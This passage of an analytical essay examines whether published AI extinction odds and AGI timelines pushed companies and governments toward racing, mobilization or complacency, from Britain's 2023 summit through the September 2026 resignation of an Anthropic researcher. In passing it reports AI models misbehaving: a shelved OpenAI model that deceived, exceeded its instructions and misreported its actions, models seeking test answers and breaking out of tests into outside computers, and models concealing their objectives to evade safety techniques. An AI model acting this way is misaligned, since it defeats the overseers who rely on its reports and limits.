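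The problem with a race to the top is that it requires the same chips, staff and frequent releases as any other race. The difference should be that rivals copy the leader's precautions as well as its speed.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Some critics say company leaders talk about danger to attract investors, who will assume that a product that might end the world must be very powerful. In 2023, the computer scientist Andrew Ng accused large technology companies of stoking fears of extinction to bring in rules that would burden their open-source competitors.

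Amodei replies that marketing doesn't explain decisions that lose money. His examples from the past year include Anthropic's support for SB 53, a California AI safety law, when regulation was politically unpopular, and its strict filters against biological weapons. Anthropic also delayed its Mythos model and refused to sell to companies based in China. Amodei concedes that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each decision. Mowshowitz agrees that the decisions were costly, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

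These costs are good evidence that Anthropic's warnings are not only advertising. Some of the warnings are also poor advertising, such as Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate a few weeks before Anthropic filed to sell shares. The costs are weaker evidence that any estimate of catastrophe caused the decisions. For example, Anthropic lost federal business in February 2026 after refusing to allow the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, but objecting to those uses doesn't require a high p(doom).

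In its S-1 filing, made public on October 26, 2026, Anthropic warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the company share this concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warns that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic incident. By Ortutay's count, 93 of the filing's 335 pages, or 28%, concern risks to investors. SpaceX used 38 of more than 250 pages for such risks, at most 15%.

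US law requires companies selling shares to disclose the risks, and a company can be sued for leaving one out. The warnings therefore differ from ordinary advertising, but companies give up little by issuing them. The passages that Nolan quotes contain no probabilities, so an investor who read only those could not tell whether Anthropic meant a risk of 25% or one in a million. Nolan gives Amodei's p(doom), between 10% and 25%, as a separate public statement.

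Anthropic told investors in an earlier draft of its IPO prospectus that the returns on its safety spending were unclear and that it had to keep releasing new models to stay competitive, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026).

Whether the warnings are sincere matters less for predicting their effects. If describing AI as powerful enough to end the world attracts investment, and that investment mostly funds faster development, the warnings contribute to racing even when the speaker believes them.

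### Safety policies and a withdrawn promise

On May 30, 2023, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Their companies later published safety frameworks that tied stronger precautions to what their models could do. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

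The dates of the companies' safety policies are consistent with published estimates having prompted them to act, and the order in which the policies appeared is consistent with Amodei's claim that rivals copy good practice. But the British government had also asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, which could explain much of the timing. The extinction statement may show that company leaders took the danger seriously, but it gave no probability and doesn't show that anyone's estimate had persuaded them.

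Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, dropped the most demanding part of the company's earlier policy. Anthropic had committed to slow down or stop, whatever its rivals did, if it couldn't show that its safeguards were good enough. The new version relies instead on a published roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, with provisions for outside review.

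Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it wouldn't help anyone if the company stopped training models while competitors continued. Amodei defended the company in October by saying it needed flexibility. Critics thought Anthropic had broken a promise. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that many people had relied on the old commitments when making important decisions.

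Amodei had given a 25% chance of things going really badly the year before. Nothing in the company's explanation suggests that this figure had fallen, so publishing a high p(doom) apparently did not make the company keep its promise. Kaplan's stated reason was what rivals would do, which can outweigh even a high risk, as in the two-developer race.

According to Time, Anthropic promised in the new policy to delay development if it both led the race and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant. That promise would matter most for a company with a long lead, which is also when caution puts a company at the least disadvantage in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A company in a close race could easily avoid having to delay.

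### Asking to slow down together

Five months later, many of the same people signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from employees of leading AI companies that asked the US government for help with what Kaplan had said was pointless for one company to do. The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, July 28, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). It had 1,224 a day later. Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

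Support for the open letter varied widely between companies. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces a rough count from the first evening, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The signers' request was modest because they wanted the tools for a slowdown, not a slowdown itself. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, as saying that they "don't want a pause".

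Timeline estimates influenced at least one signer, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI. He wrote that many experts considered an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, plausible within two years, and that this made it urgent to start building the tools. He used the forecast to argue for mobilization instead of racing.

But the letter also came about a week after news of the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's models tried to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. Another OpenAI signer wrote that recent events had shown that alignment needed more resources than the company had thought. Gathering over a thousand names probably took more than a week, so the breach is unlikely to explain the whole letter, though it may well have added signatures.

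Soares criticized the letter for not including a p(doom). It opens by saying that a better future with AI "is not guaranteed", while Soares says experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilization is 2–20% or above 90%. Mowshowitz also disliked the opening, but argued that leaving out the full danger let people sign without endorsing a particular view of it. His argument implies that fewer people would have signed if the letter had included a number.

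Companies can also influence forecasts. After the letter came out, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for the scenario *AI 2027*, revised a published set of probabilities for how the world would handle AI and became more optimistic. Researchers who compare the dates of forecasts and company decisions therefore need to allow for decisions that changed the forecasts.

The companies made bigger sacrifices after seeing their own models misbehave. OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face breach and restricted researchers' access to it. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that by late September both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing some of their training to improve safety.

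### The model OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example of what can change a company's plans. OpenAI had expected to release the model in October 2026, but confirmed on September 28 that it wouldn't, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. It did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorized scope and how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

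Jain identified a specific decision, its date and the test results behind it. Competition can't easily explain the decision, since it would have favored a release. Concern about revenue might explain it, because customers don't want an AI agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. Fear of extinction was also getting unusual public attention that month, which could have made OpenAI stricter about an ambiguous result.

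A test result is much more useful for a release decision than a p(doom) because it concerns one model, engineers can compare it with the previous model's result, and someone at the company has the authority to act on it. Astra's tests would barely have changed a 20% estimate of the chance of extinction this century. A test score is also closer to the margin format, because it can show how far a model falls short of a standard and what engineers need to fix.

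Published probabilities may still influence a company before it tests a model, because leaders who consider catastrophe possible are more likely to run safety tests and to give a safety team the power to stop a release. This influence would be hard to detect, since nobody would need to mention p(doom) when the test results came in.

### When a company calls its own risk low

Anthropic also publishes an assessment of its own models. Its *Risk Report* (2026), released on August 14 and covering the period to July 15, deals with misalignment, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*).

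Anthropic states its main claims in words rather than numbers. It considers severe misalignment that is both pervasive and undetected "very unlikely" in its models, and thinks its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed. Readers can reasonably assign different probabilities to those phrases. The table shows the resulting chance of catastrophe, assuming that a misaligned model would cause one unless the safeguards prevented it.

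| "Very unlikely" to be misaligned | "Somewhat likely" to be stopped | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 60% | 2% |
| 10% | 55% | 4.5% |

The highest result is 15 times the lowest. A reader could accept the whole assessment and still call 0.3% low and 4.5% intolerable, much as Kennedy and the general understood "a fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the misalignment claim in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on trust in Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

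This makes the agreement less reassuring than it sounds. If the risk is low because the models have limited ability, the case weakens with each more capable model, and a rating for July's models is a poor guide to the next ones. The review was also fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, although it made no redactions and METR didn't change its conclusions.

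METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a second review with much more access to Anthropic's data, again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. However, it considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for the automation of AI research, which Anthropic had updated since its previous risk report. The review showed the limits of thresholds set by a company. Unlike asteroid agencies, which agree on their thresholds internationally, Anthropic writes its own, can change them, and judges whether it has crossed them.

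Outsiders can check only part of METR's judgment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative, according to METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers, which is a sensible precaution when developers are competing.

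Measurements may also become less reliable. Cotra notes that researchers have no settled way to test whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and that training may only teach models to do well on the tests. In its share filing, Anthropic told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. It said its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". If that happens, a good test result would be a weaker reason to release a model, and companies would have to rely more on the kind of judgment that a p(doom) expresses.

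## What governments did after estimates were published

Government decisions are better documented than company decisions, because ministers and legislators have to explain theirs publicly. A published estimate probably influenced a decision if an official cited it when explaining the decision, the decision came soon after the estimate was published, and nothing else explains the decision as well. Complacency is the hardest effect to detect this way, because an official who reads a reassuring forecast and does nothing rarely says so publicly.

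### Britain in 2023

Eight days after AI company leaders signed the extinction statement of May 30, 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. The UK Government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, noted that leading experts had warned only the week before that AI could endanger humanity.

Sunak quoted the statement in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), six days before the summit opened at Bletchley Park. He argued that leaders had a responsibility to act when so many of the biggest developers were warning about their own technology. He also announced the AI Safety Institute, a government body that would test new models.

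Much of the UK government's work on AI risk was under way before the warning, so it is hard to tell how much the warning contributed to the action that followed within months, even though an official cited it twice. The government's March 2023 white paper, as quoted in a response by CSER, a Cambridge research center on existential risk, had already listed existential risks from artificial general intelligence among "high impact but low probability" dangers. The government had also set up a £100 million AI taskforce before the statement came out. The UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) reports that Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on May 24, and Fox Business' *British Prime Minister, AI company leaders vow to work together* reports that they discussed existential threats.

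Sunak had commercial and diplomatic motives too. In a speech on June 12, published by the UK Government (2023), he said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) reports that policymakers panicked after the extinction statement, but also that observers saw the summit as a bid for influence. Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, says rapid advances in the technology drove delegates to act.

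The statement probably helped determine the summit's subject and timing. The government must already have known about the danger, and the statement didn't lead to the first £100 million.

The British government had numbers available, since an earlier round of Grace's survey had produced a median of 5% in 2022, but Sunak described loss of control only as among the "most unlikely but extreme" cases and told people not to lose sleep over it. Government scientists were wary of numbers. The UK Government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* cited surveys whose dates for a 50% chance of human-level AI ranged from 2040 to 2068, and reported that the experts consulted gave dates from 2025 to never. It called quantitative forecasting "a limited tool" and noted that many of the people predicting AGI soon had a commercial interest in it. On extinction, it said only that there was insufficient evidence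 to rule it out and that many experts thought it highly unlikely.

A UK Government discussion paper for the summit concluded that the risks needed more research "regardless of likelihood". That is reasonable for a decision this cheap. When British officials appraise safety measures, they value preventing one death at around £2 million, so £100 million is worth spending if it saves 50 lives on average. In a country of 67 million people, cutting the chance of extinction by less than one in a million would achieve that. People with a p(doom) of 0.1% and 50% could therefore both support the taskforce, but they would disagree about halting AI development, which would cost vastly more. Sunak avoided that argument by promising "not to rush to regulate".

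The summit's results followed the same pattern. Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* lists a scientific report led by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and a series of further summits, and judges the package close to the best anyone could have expected two weeks earlier. The UK Government also gave the new institute priority access to some of Britain's largest computers, as it announced at the launch. The institute survived Sunak's election defeat in 2024, though the next government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government thus mobilized money and staff but did not introduce binding rules.

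The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argues that existential concerns became the main focus in 2023 and often drew attention away from harms that companies were already causing. It also observes that the consensus on guardrails soon collapsed. Within fifteen months, OpenAI's Sam Altman went from telling Congress that regulation was essential to lobbying against a minor safety provision.

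### Warnings in the US Congress

American legislators were using experts' warnings well before September 2026, often alongside warnings about China. At a House hearing on June 25, 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight an army of machines. He then said that China was "making an all-out push to dominate AGI" and that the nightmare scenario should wake Congress up (transcript, U.S. Congress, 2025).

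A legislator could take that as a reason to race or to regulate, and Krishnamoorthi wanted safeguards. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that he was working on an AGI Safety Act that would require both American and Chinese AGI to follow human values and the law. Beall (2025), a former Pentagon official, tried to separate the two ideas, testifying that the United States was in two races with China, a familiar one for commercial, military and political advantage and an unprecedented one toward superintelligence. Representative Jill Tokuda concluded from this testimony that superintelligence was one of the largest existential threats facing the country.

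Senator Bernie Sanders came closer to using a p(doom) directly. He cited Hinton's 10–20% estimate, and in March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill to halt construction of new AI data centers until Congress passed safeguards. The bill, which Congress didn't pass, is the clearest match between a published probability and a particular piece of legislation. But Sanders also argued for the halt because of lost jobs, electricity bills and the power of technology billionaires, and he had campaigned against the power of billionaires for decades before Hinton gave his estimate.

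The danger of AI was one of many concerns competing for lawmakers' attention. An article republished by the Office of Rep. Min describes a 2026 House roundtable at which lawmakers met AI executives and academics. One representative raised the government's use of AI in the war with Iran, AI's energy use and its possible effects on the climate.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, an essay arguing that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" and that the US government would end up running the project to build it. Five months later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, put a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI at the top of its annual recommendations. It recommended multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and said the defense secretary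 should give AI supplies the highest national priority.

The reasoning closely matches what Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine. They note that Aschenbrenner and others who hold it don't confidently predict that American-led democracies will win, and regard China as a serious contender. This doubt makes racing seem imperative, much as a narrow lead is more dangerous than a wide one in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

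But the recommendation gives no date for AGI and names no forecast, so the case fails the first part of the test. There are also other good explanations for the recommendation. Congress created the commission to look for threats from China. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, advised the chief executive of Palantir, a company that sells AI software to the government. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies and investors promoted the idea of a race in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen, for example, used the prospect of Chinese dominance to argue against AI safety rules.

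Congress didn't create the program either. In November 2025, President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission and compared its ambition to the Manhattan Project's, but it was meant to use AI for scientific research, not to build AGI.

A forecast made in private may have influenced policy more directly. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defense research institute RUSI, cites a New York Times report that Altman told Trump AGI would arrive during his presidency. One of Trump's first acts on returning to office was an executive order to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The forecast could explain the order, but so could the Republican platform of July 2024, which had already promised to repeal President Joe Biden's order on AI. Altman was seeking support for an enormous program of data centers.

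The administration's next actions look like racing. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety. In May, the Commerce Department rescinded a Biden-era rule on exporting AI chips two days before it was due to take effect, saying it would have stifled innovation. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) concludes that the United States had removed the previous government's regulations for the sake of speed.

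Officials have used the AI race to justify different policies. According to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks cited the need to win it as a reason to sell advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Biden's officials had restricted chip exports to protect the same American lead. A forecast that the race is nearly over therefore doesn't settle whether a government should sell chips or withhold them.

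### What Vance took from *AI 2027*

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional American company automates AI research and soon develops superintelligence. In one ending, the United States and China race and humanity dies. In the other, the company slows down and keeps control of its AI. Rodriguez and Cox say that millions of people have read the scenario, including Vice President Vance.

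In a May 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, Vance said that he had read the paper and worried about the subject. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because if China didn't pause too, Americans might find themselves "enslaved" to Chinese AI.

People who wanted a pause disagreed about Vance's answer. Some thought it showed that the scenario had failed completely, because he had taken a warning about racing as a reason to race. Others found it remarkable that a vice president treated a pause as possible at all. They pointed out that the US government had been competing with China over new technologies for a decade and didn't need a scenario to get the idea.

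The dates support the second group, at least on causation. Vance gave his Paris speech two months before *AI 2027* came out, so the scenario didn't cause him to favor an AI race, and he apparently still favored one afterward.

AI 2027 can be read both ways. In its happier ending, as summarized on the scenario's website, China also has a superintelligence that its makers don't control. The American system is more capable and has more computing power, so the United States can strike a favorable deal. The Chinese AI gets resources in deep space in return for cooperating. A reader who already wants to beat China could reasonably conclude that slowing down is safe only for a country with a big lead, and that getting that lead comes first.

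Vance was closer to complacent about jobs. He told Douthat that the cash machine had not put bank tellers out of work and that there were more tellers today than when it was invented. Matthew Yglesias replied in Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously* that teller employment peaked in 2007 and has since fallen by about half, though he gave Vance credit for engaging with AI more than Trump or most Democrats had. In the interview with Douthat, Vance worried about losing control of AI, was unsure whether the United States could pause when China might not, and played down the threat to jobs. Since one official can hold all of these views, asking whether a forecast makes governments race or mobilize may be too coarse a question.

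Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, told readers of the AI Futures Project blog that the team's first priority was being correct and its second was explaining itself to a wide audience. Reaching powerful groups, which would include people like Vance, was "maybe third".

### China's warnings and the Shenzhen talks

Vance asked whether China would slow down too. China's public statements have since become more encouraging on that point, though hard to interpret. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang opened a conference in Shanghai with a plan for global AI governance. The National Institute for Public Policy describes the plan as Beijing's response to the American push for speed.

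In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay cited current model behavior, the kind of evidence that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

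Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. Trump said they agreed they needed some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that, in the Chinese account, both countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that this agreement appeared in no written statement.

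Nobody can trace such vague commitments to a forecast, and the leaders had been hearing about AI risk from many sources since alarm spread in Washington and London that September. China also has a strategic reason to call for restraint, because its best models are some months behind America's and a slowdown would hurt America more. Yet the talks bear directly on whether to race because, as in the two-developer game, restraint can make sense if the rival seems likely to hold back too. A verified agreement would be much stronger evidence of that than an unwritten promise, which is weak evidence.

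The AI Futures Project now recommends such an agreement. In its *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, the two countries sign a verified deal to prevent a runaway intelligence explosion, so superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a decade of work on keeping it under control. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would slow research, force AI companies to be more open, and spread power across more companies and countries.

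### When the date slips

A timeline estimate can cause a different kind of complacency if the event seems late. The title of *AI 2027* created this risk. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median estimate for AGI was 2028, and he recalls that his coauthor Eli Lifland's was 2030 or 2032. A skeptical reader told him on the AI Futures Project blog that many people had nevertheless taken 2027 as a confident prediction, and that it had become the group's claim to fame.

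The forecasts then moved in both directions. By September 2025, Kokotajlo was talking about AGI by 2029. That December, the group released a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than its previous model. In the spring of 2026, the forecasters moved their dates earlier again after faster progress. The 2040 in the title of their latest scenario is a date they want governments to aim for, but anyone who sees only the two titles could think the forecast had moved 13 years later.

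Some officials declared the forecasts wrong before 2027. In August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, a model that many people found disappointing, Sacks wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". In those narratives, he argued, one model would pull ahead of the rest and reach godlike superintelligence, but in reality several companies were close together. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that was now "effectively proven wrong".

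Sacks's point about competition was fair, since the story included a leader pulling ahead, and that hadn't happened. But 2027 was still more than a year away, and a model that falls short of expectations in 2025 is weak evidence about an event forecast for 2028 or later. The reassurance also looked weaker by October 2026, when METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

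A forecast date that passes without AGI arriving should often change a reader's mind only slightly. Suppose a reader trusts two forecasters equally, and one gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 while the other gives it 5%. If it doesn't arrive, the first forecaster had given that result a 60% chance and the second 95%, so the reader's trust in the first should fall from 50% to 60/(60 + 95), or about 39%. If the reader wrongly remembers the first forecast as 90%, trust falls to 10/(10 + 95), or about 10%, and most of that drop comes from the misremembered number.

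Sacks and Krishnan meet the first part of the test better than almost anyone, because they named the failed forecasts as their reason for dismissing the danger, but they don't meet the rest. The administration had turned against AI regulation in January 2025, and Republicans in Congress had tried to pass a ten-year ban on state AI laws that spring and summer, before GPT-5 came out. When AGI didn't arrive as forecast, the administration gained another argument for a policy it already had. Sacks also doubted the warnings for reasons unrelated to timing. By November 2025 he was blaming the public's fear of AI on campaigns paid for by the funder Open Philanthropy, according to Fortune (2025). The organization replied that leaders across the political spectrum shared its view of the risks.

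### Evidence from weather warnings

Weather forecasters have studied whether false alarms about tornadoes and ice make people ignore the next warning. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), the psychologists Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had participants decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but not salting brought a large penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. A computerized adviser recommended when to salt, and its rate of false alarms varied between groups.

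Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions. Modest reductions in the rate did not significantly change whether people followed the advice. Adding the probability of freezing led people to follow the advice more often and make better decisions.

Real disasters suggest a larger effect. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), compared American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Where the recent share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths from a tornado were 12% to 29% higher. The researchers may not have fully accounted for other differences between areas, but their evidence comes from people whose lives were at stake.

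Neither study fits AI closely. Everyone can see within an hour or so whether a tornado warning was right, but a warning about superintelligence doesn't expire. If the predicted date passes without disaster, the danger may have been imaginary or may only be late. People in the salting experiment also had many nights to learn how far to trust the adviser, whereas a government gets few chances to check a forecast of AGI and none to check a forecast of extinction. A government also has more reason to resent a false alarm, because halting AI development needlessly could sacrifice years of economic growth, while a householder who shelters needlessly loses an hour.

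The benefit of stating a probability seems to be the finding most likely to carry over. People who hear "a 40% chance by the end of 2027" rather than just "2027" know in advance that the event probably won't happen by then.

### How many cases pass

| Case | Response | Did an official cite an estimate? | What followed | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2023 | Mobilization | Yes, a warning without a probability | Summit and safety institute | Earlier plans, ChatGPT and a bid for influence |
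| House hearing, 2025 | Mobilization and racing | A warning without a probability | A proposed bill | Rivalry with China |
| Sanders, 2025–26 | Mobilization | Yes, Hinton's 10–20% | A bill that did not pass | Jobs, electricity bills and corporate power |
| AGI Manhattan Project, 2024 | Racing | No | No such program | The commission's focus on China, and lobbying |
| Trump's AI policy, 2025 | Racing | Not publicly | Deregulation and chip sales | Campaign promises and lobbying |
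| Vance and *AI 2027*, 2025 | Disputed | Yes, the scenario | No visible change | He already favored speed |
| Sacks and Krishnan, 2025 | Complacency | Yes, as a failed forecast | Existing policy continued | Earlier opposition to regulation |
| *Qiushi* and Shenzhen, 2026 | Mobilization | None that anyone has identified | Unwritten commitments | AI incidents and strategic interest |

None of the eight cases passes the whole test for a published probability or date. Britain comes close as a case of mobilization if a warning without a number counts, but no case comes close for racing or complacency. Sanders is the only one of these officials who tied a p(doom) to a specific proposal, and he couldn't get it through Congress. The missile gap of the late 1950s is still a better-documented case of racing than anything governments have done about AI, because of McNamara's later admission.

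## The extinction odds that went viral in September 2026

Few voters had heard of the forecasts that Vance, Sacks and other officials discussed. But in September 2026, a researcher's warning that AI could kill everyone passed 100 million views overnight, and one of his colleagues added a p(doom) to it. People had given similar warnings and odds before with far less effect, so we can roughly compare this episode with those earlier ones.

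### A resignation and a reply

On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (2026). He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they expected any rival to be less careful. He also wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

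Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that the most senior employees were the most worried.

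In the passages that journalists quoted, Coxon gave a deadline but no probability. The 10% estimate came from Hubinger, so the view counts for Coxon's post don't measure how many people saw it. The two claims also cover different periods. If the annual risk is constant, a 10% chance over ten years means about a 4% chance by the end of 2030.

Coxon told Axios in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that pressure to race would force companies to cut corners. He also described "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which he thought helped justify pushing ahead. If he and Marks are right, a high p(doom) is common among the people racing, but their fear of rivals outweighs it.

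### The number was not new

Hinton had been giving odds of 10–20% for years, and Amodei, Hubinger's chief executive, had put the chance of things going very badly at 25%. Hubinger added a ten-year limit, but anyone who had followed the debate would have learned little from his estimate.

People had also resigned over safety before. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", which drew about 1 million views in two days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports both counts. Coxon's post passed 115 million views, roughly 19 times Leike's total.

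The table compares the circumstances of six warnings, including the letter in which AI company employees asked for tools to pace development.

| Warning | Odds given | Had AI models recently broken out of tests? | Did most Americans oppose new data centers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton leaves Google, May 2023 | 10–20% | No | No |
| Leike leaves OpenAI, May 2024 | None | No | No |
| Amodei's estimate, 2025 | 25% | No | No |
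| Sharma leaves Anthropic, February 2026 | None | No | Opinion was just turning |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | None | Yes | Yes |
| Coxon and Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% | Yes | Yes |

Amodei gave a higher figure than Hubinger and held a more senior job, but his figure didn't cause an uproar, so a high estimate from a senior person isn't enough to cause one.

### Why this warning spread

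Coxon was harder to dismiss as a salesman than Amodei because he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, although he still had equity in OpenAI. Hubinger and two other safety researchers who still worked at Anthropic then backed him up. But Axios reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing.

Recent events also made the warning easier to believe. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) recounts how, over the summer, OpenAI and then Anthropic admitted that models had escaped from their tests and got into other organizations' computers. People calling for action gave these incidents as a major reason. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to OpenAI about plans for a Senate investigation of the Hugging Face breach. On September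 16, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute urged the Senate to pass binding safety standards. Its letter, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), cited the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts" but no probability.

Anger over data centers may have made people more receptive to the warning. Lichtenberg cites three polling organizations that found opinion on the centers shifting in February and March 2026 from an even three-way split to majority opposition. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought that building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about their electricity rates. Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning, which fits this explanation, but it is unclear why worry about electricity bills would lead people to share a post about extinction.

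The July letter is a problem for both explanations. The breakouts had already happened, people were already angry, and the signers included some of the most senior people in the industry, yet the letter caused far less alarm than Coxon's post. It was much milder, and nobody had resigned. Plain language about death may therefore have mattered, with or without a percentage.

Lichtenberg also suggests a less flattering cause, the "availability cascade" described by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People find a danger more plausible the more often they hear about it, so each expression of alarm makes others more likely to believe in the danger and express alarm themselves. This can happen whether or not the original warning is true.

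In a related model, the information cascade, a large crowd can add very little information. Suppose half of all warnings are sound, and each person's private judgment of a warning is right two times out of three. If the first two people both endorse a warning, the odds that it is sound are 4 to 1. A third person who privately doubts it should cut those odds to 2 to 1, which still favors endorsing it. Everyone after that is in the same position. A million endorsements would then contain no more information than the first two, and one in five such cascades would support an unsound warning.

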